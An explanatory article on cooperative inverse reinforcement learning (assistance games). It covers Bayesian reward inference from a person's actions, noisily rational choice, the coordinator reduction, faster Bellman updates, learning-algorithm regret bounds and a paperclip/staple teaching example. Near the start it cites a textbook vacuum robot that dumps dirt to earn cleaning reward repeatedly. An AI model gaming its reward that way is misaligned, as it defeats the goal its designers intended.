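# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: how an assistant infers a person's goal from what the person does

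## What does it mean to infer a goal from behaviour?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that has to serve a person's goal without knowing at the start what it is. The person knows the goal, and the machine has to work it out from what the person does while both act in the same surroundings. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model, which later writers also call the assistance game. The person is the principal and the machine is the assistant, though many papers say "human" and "robot".

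Inferring goals from behaviour is useful because people are bad at writing their goals down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, forever. An assistant that infers the goal from behaviour relies on a theory of how goals produce behaviour instead of a written formula like this one, and most of the subject's difficulties come from that theory.

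### Planning forwards

The theory starts from ordinary planning, where the goal is given and the task is to find good behaviour. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) illustrates this with golf. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next: the hole, the score, the number of the stroke, and where the ball lies. An *action* is a choice of club and type of shot. Because shots go astray, an action leads to each possible next state only with some probability. The *reward function* assigns a number to what happens, and in golf each stroke has a reward of −1. The states, actions, probabilities and rewards, together with a discount factor γ that shrinks rewards the later they arrive, form a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard description of one agent making a series of choices. "Markov" means that if the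 present state is known, knowing the past as well would not improve predictions of the future.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. "With 150 metres to go and the wind behind, take the eight iron" is a fragment of one. To compare actions, a planner needs the *Q-value*, the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and playing on from there:

Q(s, a) = reward now + γ × (expected value of the next state)

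Suppose a golfer who hits over a lake needs 4.6 strokes on average to finish the hole, including this one, and a golfer who goes round it needs 4.2. If each stroke has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, the Q-values are −4.6 and −4.2. Going round is therefore better by 0.4, even though the shot over the lake sometimes succeeds. A Q-value includes all expected future reward, not just the reward from the next step, so a detour can be rational.

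Part of the state is often *hidden*, which makes the planning problem a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a kitchen example. A principal wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and the assistant can see the ingredients but not which recipe the principal has in mind. The assistant instead has a *belief*, a probability for each recipe, which might start at one half each. The belief should hardly change when the principal reaches for bread, which both recipes need, but it should change a great deal when the principal reaches for a tomato, which only the soup needs.

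### Running the planner backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the planning problem by starting with behaviour and finding the reward function it serves. As Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, an observer must determine what an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it could sense, and a model of the environment. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), Russell had in mind models of human and animal behaviour, and he pointed out that a reward function transfers to new conditions better than a policy does. For example, a commuter's policy might be to board the number 4 tram at ten past eight. If the line closes, that policy is useless, but an observer who knows that the commuter wants to arrive by nine and spend little can work out which bus to take.

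In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) formulated the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour in Markov decision processes and gave three algorithms for solving it. Two are for an observer who knows the agent's entire policy, and the third is for the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of observed paths. They assumed that the behaviour was optimal. Usually, many reward functions fit that assumption (a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal), so they used a heuristic to choose among them, preferring rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

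That leaves the observer with one answer and no measure of doubt. It also leaves no room for a person who opens the wrong cupboard. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both at once by treating each action as evidence, of limited strength, about the reward. Write θ for the goal, the hidden quantity that fixes the reward function. Their assumption about the person is that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its Q-value:

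P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each action's exponential by the sum over all available actions gives probabilities that add up to 1. A person who chooses in this way is called *noisily rational*, or *Boltzmann-rational*, after the Boltzmann distribution in physics, which has the same form. Better actions are more likely, so small mistakes are common and serious ones are rare. The number β (Ramachandran and Amir write α) controls how rare serious mistakes are. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the best action approaches 1.

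Bayes' rule then turns a theory of action into a theory of inference:

new belief in θ ∝ P(a | s, θ) × old belief in θ

The more likely an action would be if the person had a particular goal, the more seeing that action raises an observer's belief in that goal. Ramachandran and Amir multiply together the probabilities of successive actions given the goal. They can do this because they assume that the person follows one fixed policy, which does not change in response to earlier events.

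### Two steps toward the coffee

A principal stands in the middle of a kitchen, with the coffee machine at one end and the tea at the other. The assistant gives each goal a probability of 0.50. A step toward the drink the principal wants is worth 2 more than a step toward the other, and β is 1.

The principal steps toward the coffee. Someone who wants coffee takes this step with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and someone who wants tea takes it with probability 0.12. The prior odds were even, so the assistant's belief that the principal wants coffee rises from 0.50 to 0.88. A second step in the same direction, with the same gap in value, makes the odds 0.88 × 0.88 to 0.12 × 0.12, and the belief rises to 0.98. If the principal then takes one step back toward the tea, the belief falls to 0.88 again.

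How fast the belief moves depends on β as much as on the steps:

| β | Before any step | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

With β = 0, the assistant's belief never changes, however long it watches, because random steps give no information about the person's goal. The β in the bottom row can make the assistant overconfident. A distracted principal who wants tea and has a true β of 0.5 will step toward the coffee 27 per cent of the time. After one such step, an assistant that assumes β = 2 will be 98 per cent sure that the principal wants coffee, when the evidence supports only 73 per cent. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) reports from theory and experiment that overestimating β is particularly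 harmful to reward inference, and that estimating β from the data helps by avoiding overestimation.

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, using the behaviour of simulated agents that were competent but not perfect. Their estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the policies computed from them lost less reward. They also proved that if an assistant must act on its present belief and will learn nothing more, its best policy is the one that is optimal for the average of the possible reward functions, each weighted by its probability.

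### Whole routes, and why the exponential

The choice rule above applies to one action at a time, so it can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose three equally good roads lead from A to B, and two of them share their first turning. The two actions at the first junction are equally good, so each gets probability one half, and the two roads that share a turning split their half between them. One road therefore gets 50 per cent and the others get 25 per cent each, only because of where the junctions lie. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) avoids this by applying the exponential to entire paths, so that equally rewarding routes are equally likely when the outcomes of actions are certain. This method follows from the principle of maximum entropy, which considers all distributions over paths that match the observed behaviour's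 average features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and selects the one that assumes the least beyond that match.

Twenty-five Pittsburgh taxi drivers supplied over 100,000 miles of GPS traces to test the models, which had to predict the route of a trip from its origin and destination. The path-level model's predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, against 77.3 per cent for the action-level rule and 72.4 per cent for a model that predicted the fastest route. The gains are statistically significant but small. The action-level rule remains the usual one in CIRL because the assistant has to respond after each action.

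Two papers give reasons for using an exponential rather than some other function that increases with value. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a version of the entropy argument for single choices. If all we know about a person is that their choices do well enough on average, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that adds no further assumption, and β is larger when the average choice falls less short of perfect. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the rule from axioms about how a stochastic chooser should behave. One consequence is that adding an irrelevant option does not change the relative preference between the others.

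Both arguments make this model a sensible default, but neither is evidence that people choose this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that other models of noisy choice are just as plausible, such as the random-utility models used in marketing research, in which a person maximises values that include random noise. Yet *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes the default as the standard model of human decision-making, and proposes only to let β vary with how reliable each piece of feedback is likely to be.

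### Inverse planning in people

Psychologists studying how people read one another's intentions arrived at nearly the same mathematics. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) proposed that observers have a model of rational planning and invert it. This approach, called *inverse planning*, uses an MDP, a softmax (another name for the exponential rule) with a parameter β, and Bayes' rule over goals.

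The 2009 paper tested the idea quantitatively. Sixteen people watched a dot, described to them as an alien, move through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. The wall in the middle of the maze was solid in some trials and had a gap in others. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, people rated goal B less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. They drew conclusions from an action the dot had not taken, as Bayes' rule requires.

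Across 99 such displays, the best model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, but a crude heuristic (the goal is whatever the dot last moved toward) reached 0.96. The model's advantage came from a small set of displays in which the latest moves were ambiguous and only the earlier path distinguished the goals. People used the whole path in these displays, which the heuristic could not do. The best model also allowed the dot's goal to change. A version with a single fixed goal reached only 0.82. When another sixteen people judged in hindsight what the dot's goal had been at an earlier moment, the fixed-goal version's correlation fell to 0.57, compared with 0.95 for the model with changing goals. CIRL treats the goal as fixed, so it may be unreliable when applied to long stretches of behaviour.

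The experiments provide good evidence about observers but none about actors, because the researchers drew the dots' paths themselves. They suggest that a principal may expect to be understood in this way, after a lifetime of interpreting other people the same way.

### Two flaws in using it to serve someone

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two problems with having the assistant watch the principal, infer the reward function, and maximise it. An example about coffee illustrates both.

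People's behaviour, especially in the morning, shows that they want coffee. An assistant that adopted the inferred reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself. This is easily fixed: the assistant's objective should always be to maximise reward *for the principal*. By watching the principal, it learns what that objective involves, which in this case is bringing them coffee.

The other flaw in plain IRL is its assumption that the principal is an expert who does the task efficiently, as if nobody were learning from it. Malik and colleagues add that plain IRL also makes the assistant a passive observer. But making one cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make coffee. The backup supplies stay in the cupboard because there are enough beans today, and nobody leaves the pot on the hot plate too long, so the assistant never sees what to do when that happens.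 A principal who wanted help tomorrow would open the cupboard and point, even though this would take extra time today. A useful assistant would ask what the steam button does, or try making a pot under guidance even if the first one turned out badly. The standard framework has no place for this kind of teaching and learning. Within it, a pause to point at a cupboard can only count as a mistake or as a sign that the principal values pointing for its own sake. To make room for such behaviour, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the principal and assistant two players in one game.

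## What is a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, and how is it solved?

A CIRL game is a two-player Markov decision process. Both players receive the same reward, but only the principal knows the goal that the reward depends on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by eight elements. The table lists them with their counterparts in the kitchen example from Malik and colleagues, where the principal wants either a sandwich or tomato soup.

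| Element | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | how much bread, meat and tomato is ready |
| A_H | the principal's actions | prepare one unit of an ingredient, or wait |
| A_R | the assistant's actions | the same four |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | no chance involved: whatever the cooks prepare joins what is already there |
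| Θ | the possible goals | sandwich, soup |
| R | the reward for a state and a pair of actions, given the goal θ | 1 for completing the right meal, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | the probability of each starting state and goal | nothing ready, each recipe at one half |
| γ | the discount on later rewards | a number from 0 to 1 |

The goal stays the same throughout the game. It can be anything that determines the reward, such as a recipe or a set of weights on speed and tidiness.

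### One round of play

Before the first round, a starting state and a goal are drawn at random from P₀. Only the principal sees the goal, but both players know P₀, so the assistant starts with the correct probability of each goal. In each round, both players observe the state and choose their actions simultaneously. Each then sees the other's action, both receive the reward, and the world moves to its next state.

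The assistant receives the reward in the sense that it counts towards the assistant's score. But the assistant's policy takes only past states and actions as input, so the assistant can't serve something and then check its score to learn what the principal wanted.

Because the players move at the same time, the assistant can respond to an action only in the next round. In some other versions of the game, they take turns. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) lets the principal move first and the assistant reply within the same round.

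An optimal solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward:

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

Here R₀ is the reward from the first round, R₁ from the second, and so on. The expectation averages over the principal's possible goals as well as chance events during the game, so a pair of policies has to do well on average across those goals. A pair that serves nine common goals perfectly and fails at a rare one can score higher than a pair that serves all ten tolerably.

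### Why teaching pays

The reward function has no term for teaching or learning, but both become worthwhile because the players share a reward. Suppose the assistant must choose one of two recipes while it still gives each a probability of one half. It will be right half the time, for an expected reward of 0.5. If a gesture from the principal would make it right nine times in ten, the expected reward rises by 0.4, so the principal gains by gesturing as long as the effort reduces the reward by less than that. The same arithmetic applies to a question from the assistant. Neither player can gain by misleading the other, since any loss falls on both.

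Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with research on optimal teaching, which looks for the examples that train a learner best. Efficient learning is the objective in that research but a by-product in a CIRL game. This changes how the teacher behaves when teaching takes effort. A teacher rewarded for making the learner more certain would go on explaining the difference between two soups that call for the same ingredients. The principal in a CIRL game would stop, because knowing the difference would not change what the assistant does.

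### When the person is part of the environment

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) presented a model that closely resembles CIRL two years earlier. In its *hidden-goal Markov decision process*, a person and an assistant take turns, the assistant sees everything except the goal, and all rewards count from the person's point of view. Unlike CIRL, the definition includes the person's policy π, which gives the probability of each action for every state and goal. The policy need not be a good one, but it is a fixed part of the problem, like the transition probabilities.

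So the assistant is the only one making decisions. It faces a collection of Markov decision processes, one for each goal, and has to work out which one it is in. This is a restricted POMDP, because the hidden part of the state, the goal, never changes during an episode.

Even with this restriction, finding the best assistance is hard. Fern and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has only one possible outcome. (PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time.) For ordinary POMDPs whose actions have only one possible outcome, the corresponding problem is only NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe is easier. The assistance problem is harder because the person's random choices can stand in for any chance event missing from the world. Fern and colleagues point out that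 the cases in their proof are peculiar, because the person's actions give almost no clue to the goal until it is too late for the assistant to use it.

They therefore studied an easier class of problems, in which the assistant offers a helping action before each of the person's moves, and the person accepts it if it is useful or ignores it without harm. In these problems, a simple policy that looks only one step ahead does nearly as well as an oracle that knows the goal. Its expected loss is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, a measure of how uncertain the goal is at the start. If all goals are equally likely, this limit grows with the logarithm of their number, so going from 10 goals to 20 raises it by the same amount as going from 1,000 to 2,000. In two game-like environments and a tool for finding folders on a computer, assistants built on the general model substantially reduced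 users' work.

In a CIRL game, the person's policy is part of the solution and can take the assistant's learning into account. With a fixed policy π, the person has no reason to teach. The modeller could make π include pointing at cupboards, but the person in the model would then point whether or not anyone was learning from it.

Fern and colleagues' approach is still used because a fixed model of the person is much easier to work with. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for building houses in Minecraft, with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. They started with a fixed model of the person and looked for the assistant's best response to it, a problem they call an *assistance POMDP*.

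### Employers and employees

The word "principal" comes from economics. In the principal–agent problem, a principal, such as an employer, needs an agent, such as an employee, to act on their behalf. The employee has their own desires and knows things the employer does not. Economists study which incentives will still lead the employee to make money for the employer.

CIRL contains no wages or penalties because the assistant has no competing desires to overcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that misalignment in AI arises entirely from the difference in information, because designers who could write down the correct reward function could simply program it in. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies the same economic framework to AI but argues that misalignment can come from objectives, from information, or from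 the question of whose interests the system should serve, and that these sources interact.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A CIRL game, by definition, has only one principal and gives the assistant that principal's reward as its own. The only possible problem is therefore one of information, so "entirely" is correct within the game. But the game can't show that a real system has the principal's reward as its objective, and it doesn't cover cases where two principals disagree. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, describes CIRL as the base case of a larger class of assistance games.

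### One planner in place of two players

Finding the best policies for a team whose members have separate private information is extremely hard, because each player has to allow for everything the others may have seen and how they would act on it. The general problem, a *decentralised* POMDP, is NEXP-complete, and algorithms for it can take doubly exponential time. A CIRL game is much simpler because the only private information is the goal, which the principal sees once at the start.

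Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to replace the two players with one imaginary planner, the *coordinator*, an idea they take from control theory. The coordinator sees the states and both players' actions, but not the goal. Each round, it gives the assistant an action and the principal a rule that lists an action for every possible goal. In the kitchen, it might have the assistant prepare meat and give the principal the rule "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". The principal takes the action listed for their goal, and the coordinator learns something about the goal from seeing that action.

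This turns the game into a POMDP with one decision-maker. Each hidden state combines a world state with a goal, so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states, where |S| is the number of world states and |Θ| is the number of goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that for any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward. Solving the POMDP therefore finds the best pair.

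The reduction also shows that some optimal pair of policies depends on the past only through the current state and the assistant's belief about the goal. In any POMDP, a planner that knows the current belief about the hidden part of the state gains nothing from also knowing how that belief came about. Here, the coordinator has seen exactly what the assistant has seen, so they have the same belief about the goal. After an hour of cooking, for example, the assistant needs to know what is on the counter and how likely each recipe is, but not who chopped what and when.

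The principal can track this belief too, since it depends only on events both players saw and policies both know. That matters because a principal who wants to teach has to know what the assistant still doesn't know.

How the assistant updates its belief depends on the principal's policy, the rule the principal follows in choosing actions. If the rule is "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup", a slice of bread raises the assistant's belief that the principal wants a sandwich from 0.5 to 1, but if the rule is "bread whatever you want", the belief stays at 0.5. To interpret one action, the assistant has to know what the principal would have done with a different goal. Lazarski and Fisac call this dependence on the principal's entire policy a distinctive feature of assistance games. It isn't a problem in Fern and colleagues' model, because the principal's policy π is fixed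 in advance, but in CIRL that policy is part of what the planner has to find.

### A code that nobody agreed on

The coordinator is imaginary, and a real principal has never heard its rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state explicitly that an optimal pair of policies is the best the two players can do, assuming they can coordinate perfectly before the principal learns the goal.

There are often several optimal pairs of policies, and the principal's policy from one pair may be useless with the assistant's policy from another. Suppose the principal can tap on the counter once or twice at no cost. One tap for soup and two for a sandwich works perfectly, and so does the reverse. But if the principal uses the first code and the assistant uses the second, the principal gets the wrong meal every time, whereas an assistant that ignored the taps and guessed at random would be right half the time.

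Hadfield-Menell's 2021 thesis examines a case of this kind in which the principal is also still learning which of several options is best. Policies that treat the principal's actions purely as messages can achieve optimal learning in this case, but they can perform arbitrarily badly if the assistant decodes the messages differently from how the principal encodes them.

The original paper says that programming both players with a set policy is clearly infeasible when one of them is a person, though it suggests that the solutions might help to train people to teach better. It does not settle how two independent players could arrive at policies that fit each other. An optimal pair of policies is therefore better read as an upper limit on what the two could achieve together than as a forecast of what a person and a machine will do when they first work together.

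### What the coordinator costs

Even with the reduction, the planning is expensive. The principal's rule assigns one of |A_H| actions to each of |Θ| goals, so the number of choices open to the coordinator in each round is

|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|

With four actions for each player and two recipes, there are 4² × 4 = 64 combinations. With ten recipes, there are about 4.2 million, and each additional recipe multiplies the number by four.

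These numbers compound because the coordinator has to compare plans, each consisting of a choice for now and a further plan for each action the principal might then take. In a small kitchen with two ingredients, three recipes and three actions for each cook, the coordinator has 3³ × 3 = 81 choices per round. A two-round plan combines one of these with a follow-up choice for each of the principal's three possible actions, which gives 81 × 81³, or about 43 million, plans before the planner discards any. If the planner had to consider only the assistant's three actions, there would be 3 × 3³ = 81 two-round plans.

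### Computing the principal's reply

Malik and colleagues got from the first number to the second by changing the *Bellman update*, the step in which a planner calculates the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. The planner starts at the last round, where values are easy to calculate, and works backwards.

Write σ for a plan for the assistant, which consists of an action a_R now and a follow-up plan for each action the principal might take. Because the planner is working backwards, it already has the value of every follow-up plan, for every goal. And because the principal knows the goal, the planner can work out what each of the principal's actions would be worth to them:

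Q_H(s, a_H, σ) = expected value of the follow-up plan for a_H, in the state that comes next

(The state s includes the goal here.) A rational principal takes the action with the highest value. The value of the whole plan is then

value of σ in s = R(s) + γ × max over a_H of Q_H(s, a_H, σ)

The planner calculates only the principal's best reply to the plan it is considering, so it never has to search through rules for the principal.

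The two-recipe kitchen, where a sandwich takes two bread and one meat and soup takes one bread, one meat and two tomatoes, shows how this works. Say that two rounds remain, nothing is ready, and there is no discounting. The plan under evaluation has the assistant prepare meat now. If the principal prepares bread in the meantime, the assistant's next action is a second slice. If the principal prepares a tomato, it is another tomato, and otherwise the assistant does nothing. The principal's four possible first actions have these values:

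| Principal's first action | If the goal is a sandwich | If the goal is soup |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | 1 | 0 |
| Tomato | 0 | 1 |
| Meat | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

A principal who wants soup should start with a tomato, get a second one from the assistant, and add the bread in the last round. Starting with bread would ruin the soup because the assistant would respond by adding one slice too many. The highest value in each column is 1, so this plan produces the intended meal whichever recipe the principal has in mind.

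Choosing the best action for each goal, one column at a time, gives the best overall rule, because once the assistant's plan is fixed, the action of a principal who wants soup doesn't affect the reward of a principal who wants a sandwich. With ten recipes and four actions, this method compares 40 values instead of 4¹⁰ (about a million) rules. Malik and colleagues proved that it finds an optimal policy for any CIRL game and reduces the time and memory needed for each step of the calculation by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|.

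### Allowing for mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that the principal never slips. Malik and colleagues' second version drops this assumption by replacing the maximum with an average:

value of σ in s = R(s) + γ × sum over a_H of π_H(a_H | Q_H) × Q_H(s, a_H, σ)

The term π_H(a_H | Q_H) is the probability that the principal takes action a_H, given the values of all the actions. This probability can follow the noisily rational rule or any other rule based on the values.

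This can change a plan's estimated value substantially. The kitchen plan above gives the principal a chance to make a mistake in each of the two rounds. With β = 5 its value falls from 1 to 0.96, and with β = 2 it falls to 0.41. A planner that assumed the principal never made mistakes would still value the plan at 1, and might choose it over a plan that mistakes would affect less.

But someone has to supply π_H, the model of how the principal's choices depend on the values. The method calculates the right answer for that model, whether or not the model describes the person in the kitchen.

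### The timings of 2018

Malik and colleagues compared the old and new updates on cooking games with two ingredients, using exact value iteration, which works through every plan that might be best. The middle column comes from the formula for the coordinator's choices, with three actions for each cook.

| Recipes | Coordinator's choices per round | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
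| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified method was about 3,500 times faster than the standard one. With four, the standard method used up the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory. Extra ingredients were harder for both methods because they give both the assistant and the principal more possible actions. With three ingredients, the standard method exceeded its two-hour limit, while the modified method took five seconds.

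The same idea improved approximate methods, which sample possible courses of play instead of working through every plan. In games with four ingredients and four recipes, a standard sampling planner reached an average reward of 0.43 after 30,000 samples and the modified one reached 0.63, with wide margins of error on both. Malik and colleagues solved one game with about 10¹⁰ states. In the larger games, they could also see how the principal signals a recipe and how much the signals help.

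These measurements are now old, but they show that the exponential factor was avoidable in a game whose longest menu had six dishes. Solving the game with the modified update still requires planning over beliefs, which Lazarski and Fisac (2026) describe as too slow for an assistant that must respond in real time. They avoid this problem by identifying a class of games in which one well-chosen action by the principal reveals the goal completely. A planner can then treat the goal as unknown at the current step and known from the next step on. This shortcut is too optimistic in most POMDPs, but it is exact in this class and makes the full game easy to solve.

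### Learning to play without a plan

All these methods compute a solution in advance for a single game with a single goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what two players can achieve if they start with no policies and learn by playing for T rounds.

Their setting differs from the original game in several ways. The hidden θ changes from round to round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues introduce it as a latent state of the world and then mostly call it a preference, but the mathematics is the same either way. It could be what the principal wants today, or the weather outside a window that only the principal can see. In each round the principal sees θ and acts, the assistant sees the action and replies, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Only what the players have learned carries over to the next round,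 so there are no plans whose reward comes only after several steps.

The assistant also sees the reward, which means it finds out after every meal how good the meal was. It can therefore learn by trial and error, without any theory of how goals produce behaviour. We can infer little from this result about the case that motivated CIRL, in which the principal's actions are the only evidence.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by *assistance regret*:

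α-assistance regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the players earned)

The best fixed pair is the one that, in hindsight, would have earned the most reward over all T rounds. The factor α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that reward the players have to match. For α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, there are efficient algorithms whose regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. Since T^(3/4) becomes small compared with T, the guaranteed average reward per round approaches 63 per cent of the best pair's. If the best pair would average 0.9 a round, the guarantee approaches 0.57. Halving the remaining shortfall per round takes sixteen times as many rounds.

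The figure of 63 per cent comes from a property called *submodularity*. An assistant's policy works like a menu. The principal orders a reply by taking an action, and chooses whichever is best given θ. Adding an item to the menu never hurts, but it helps less the more items the menu already has. For problems with this property, efficient algorithms can get within a factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best choice.

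No efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP, which is widely believed to be false. The proof starts from a classic puzzle, which is to pick k of many overlapping sets so that together they cover as many elements as possible. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that beating 1 − 1/e on this puzzle is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn the puzzle into an assistance game in which the principal has k signals and each possible reply satisfies some set of preferences. An assistance algorithm with a better guarantee would therefore also beat 1 − 1/e on the puzzle. This limit applies to the worst case, and a particular kitchen may be much easier.

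Both players have to follow algorithms. The principal's algorithm calculates policies for the whole team, changes them rarely, and carries out the principal's part. The assistant's algorithm runs a separate trial-and-error learner for each action the principal might take, and adapts each time the policies change. An advantage is that the assistant needs to know only its own options and the rewards it gets. But the guarantee does not cover a principal who behaves as people ordinarily do.

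The positive result also does not cover preferences that react to the players, because it requires nature to fix the whole list of θs before the first round. If nature can choose each θ in response to earlier play, then in some games every learning algorithm falls short of the best fixed pair by a constant amount per round, however long play continues. With four actions for the principal and at least five preferences, the shortfall can be 0.3 per round. The proof relies on an opponent who picks the worst preference every time. A diner whose tastes drift towards what the assistant has been serving is a milder case, but the positive result does not cover it either.

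Much of the slowness comes from the assistant having to rediscover its part each time the principal's algorithm changes the team's policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the players can avoid this by agreeing before play on a random string of the principal's actions and a code that translates sequences of actions into policies for the assistant. When the policies change, the principal plays the string as a call sign, then uses the code to send the assistant its new policy. If each player has four actions and the game lasts a million rounds, the call sign takes 20 actions and the policy another 4. The chance that the call sign turns up by accident in normal play is at most one in a million.

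Regret then grows with √T instead of T^(3/4), again ignoring logarithmic factors, so playing four times as many rounds halves the average shortfall per round. No algorithm can do better than √T. It is still unknown whether two players can match this rate without agreeing on a code beforehand.

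## Why does a good teacher not simply act as an expert would?

A principal in a CIRL game will choose an action with a smaller immediate reward if the assistant learns enough from that action to earn more later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a game about office supplies, small enough to solve by hand. The principal acts once, and then the assistant acts once, using what the principal's action revealed. The game is a very simple case of *apprenticeship learning*, in which a machine watches someone do a task in a learning phase and then works alone in a deployment phase.

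### Paperclips and staples

The principal can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The assistant can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The goal θ is a number between 0 and 1. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, so the reward for p paperclips and q staples is

θp + (1 − θ)q

At the start, every value of θ is equally likely.

It is easiest to begin with the assistant's turn. The assistant will get no more evidence, so it should pick the option with the highest expected reward. Because the reward is linear in θ, this depends only on the mean of the assistant's belief, m:

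| Assistant's option | Expected reward | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| 90 staples | 90(1 − m) | m is below 4/9 |
| 50 of each | 50 | m is between 4/9 and 5/9 |
| 90 paperclips | 90m | m is above 5/9 |

The assistant should therefore act as if θ were exactly m. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for the deployment phase of any apprenticeship game by extending Ramachandran and Amir's result about an assistant that will learn nothing more. If the assistant could still ask a question, it would matter whether a mean of 0.5 came from certainty that θ is 0.5 or from 0 and 1 being equally likely.

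A principal who gives a *demonstration by expert* does whatever earns the most on the principal's own turn, as if no assistant were watching. This expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 0.5 all three choices are equally good, and the expert makes one of each.

An assistant that expects the person to act as an expert would can estimate θ from each choice. If the person makes two staples, θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5, so m is 0.25 and the assistant makes 90 staples. If the person makes two paperclips, m is 0.75 and the assistant makes 90 paperclips. If the person makes one of each, θ is 0.5 and the assistant makes 50 of each. This is plain IRL, and it is the assistant's best response to an expert.

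But acting as an expert is not the principal's best response to this assistant. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are worth very slightly more than paperclips:

| | Principal makes two staples | Principal makes one of each |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from the principal's turn | 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Reward from the assistant's turn | 90 × 0.51 = 45.90 | 50.00 |
| Total | 46.92 | 51.00 |

The principal gives up 0.02 in reward and gains 4.10. The expert's choice fails here because an expert makes two staples whether θ is 0.49 or 0.02. The difference between those goals hardly matters for the principal's two items but matters a lot for the assistant's much larger batch.

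Making one of each always leads to a total of 1 + 50 = 51, whatever θ is. Making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ). The two are equal when

51 = 92(1 − θ), so θ = 41/92, or about 0.446

By symmetry, the other boundary is 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these values the principal should make one of each. The assistant's replies stay the same when the principal adopts this policy. Two staples now imply a mean of 0.22 instead of 0.25, but making 90 staples is still the best reply. The two policies are therefore best responses to each other.

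Averaged over all values of θ, the better policy raises the expected total only slightly, from 69 with an expert principal to about 69.27. Only 11 per cent of goals fall in the range where the two policies differ. Within that range, the gain rises from zero at the edges to almost 5 as θ approaches 0.5, where the total is 51 with the better policy and 46 with the expert. The average also had little room to rise, since an assistant that knew θ from the start would bring it only to 69.28.

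### An assumption that undermines itself

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that in some apprenticeship games, expert demonstration is not a best response to an assistant that expects it. One game is enough to prove this, but it doesn't show how common such games are or how much teaching helps in them.

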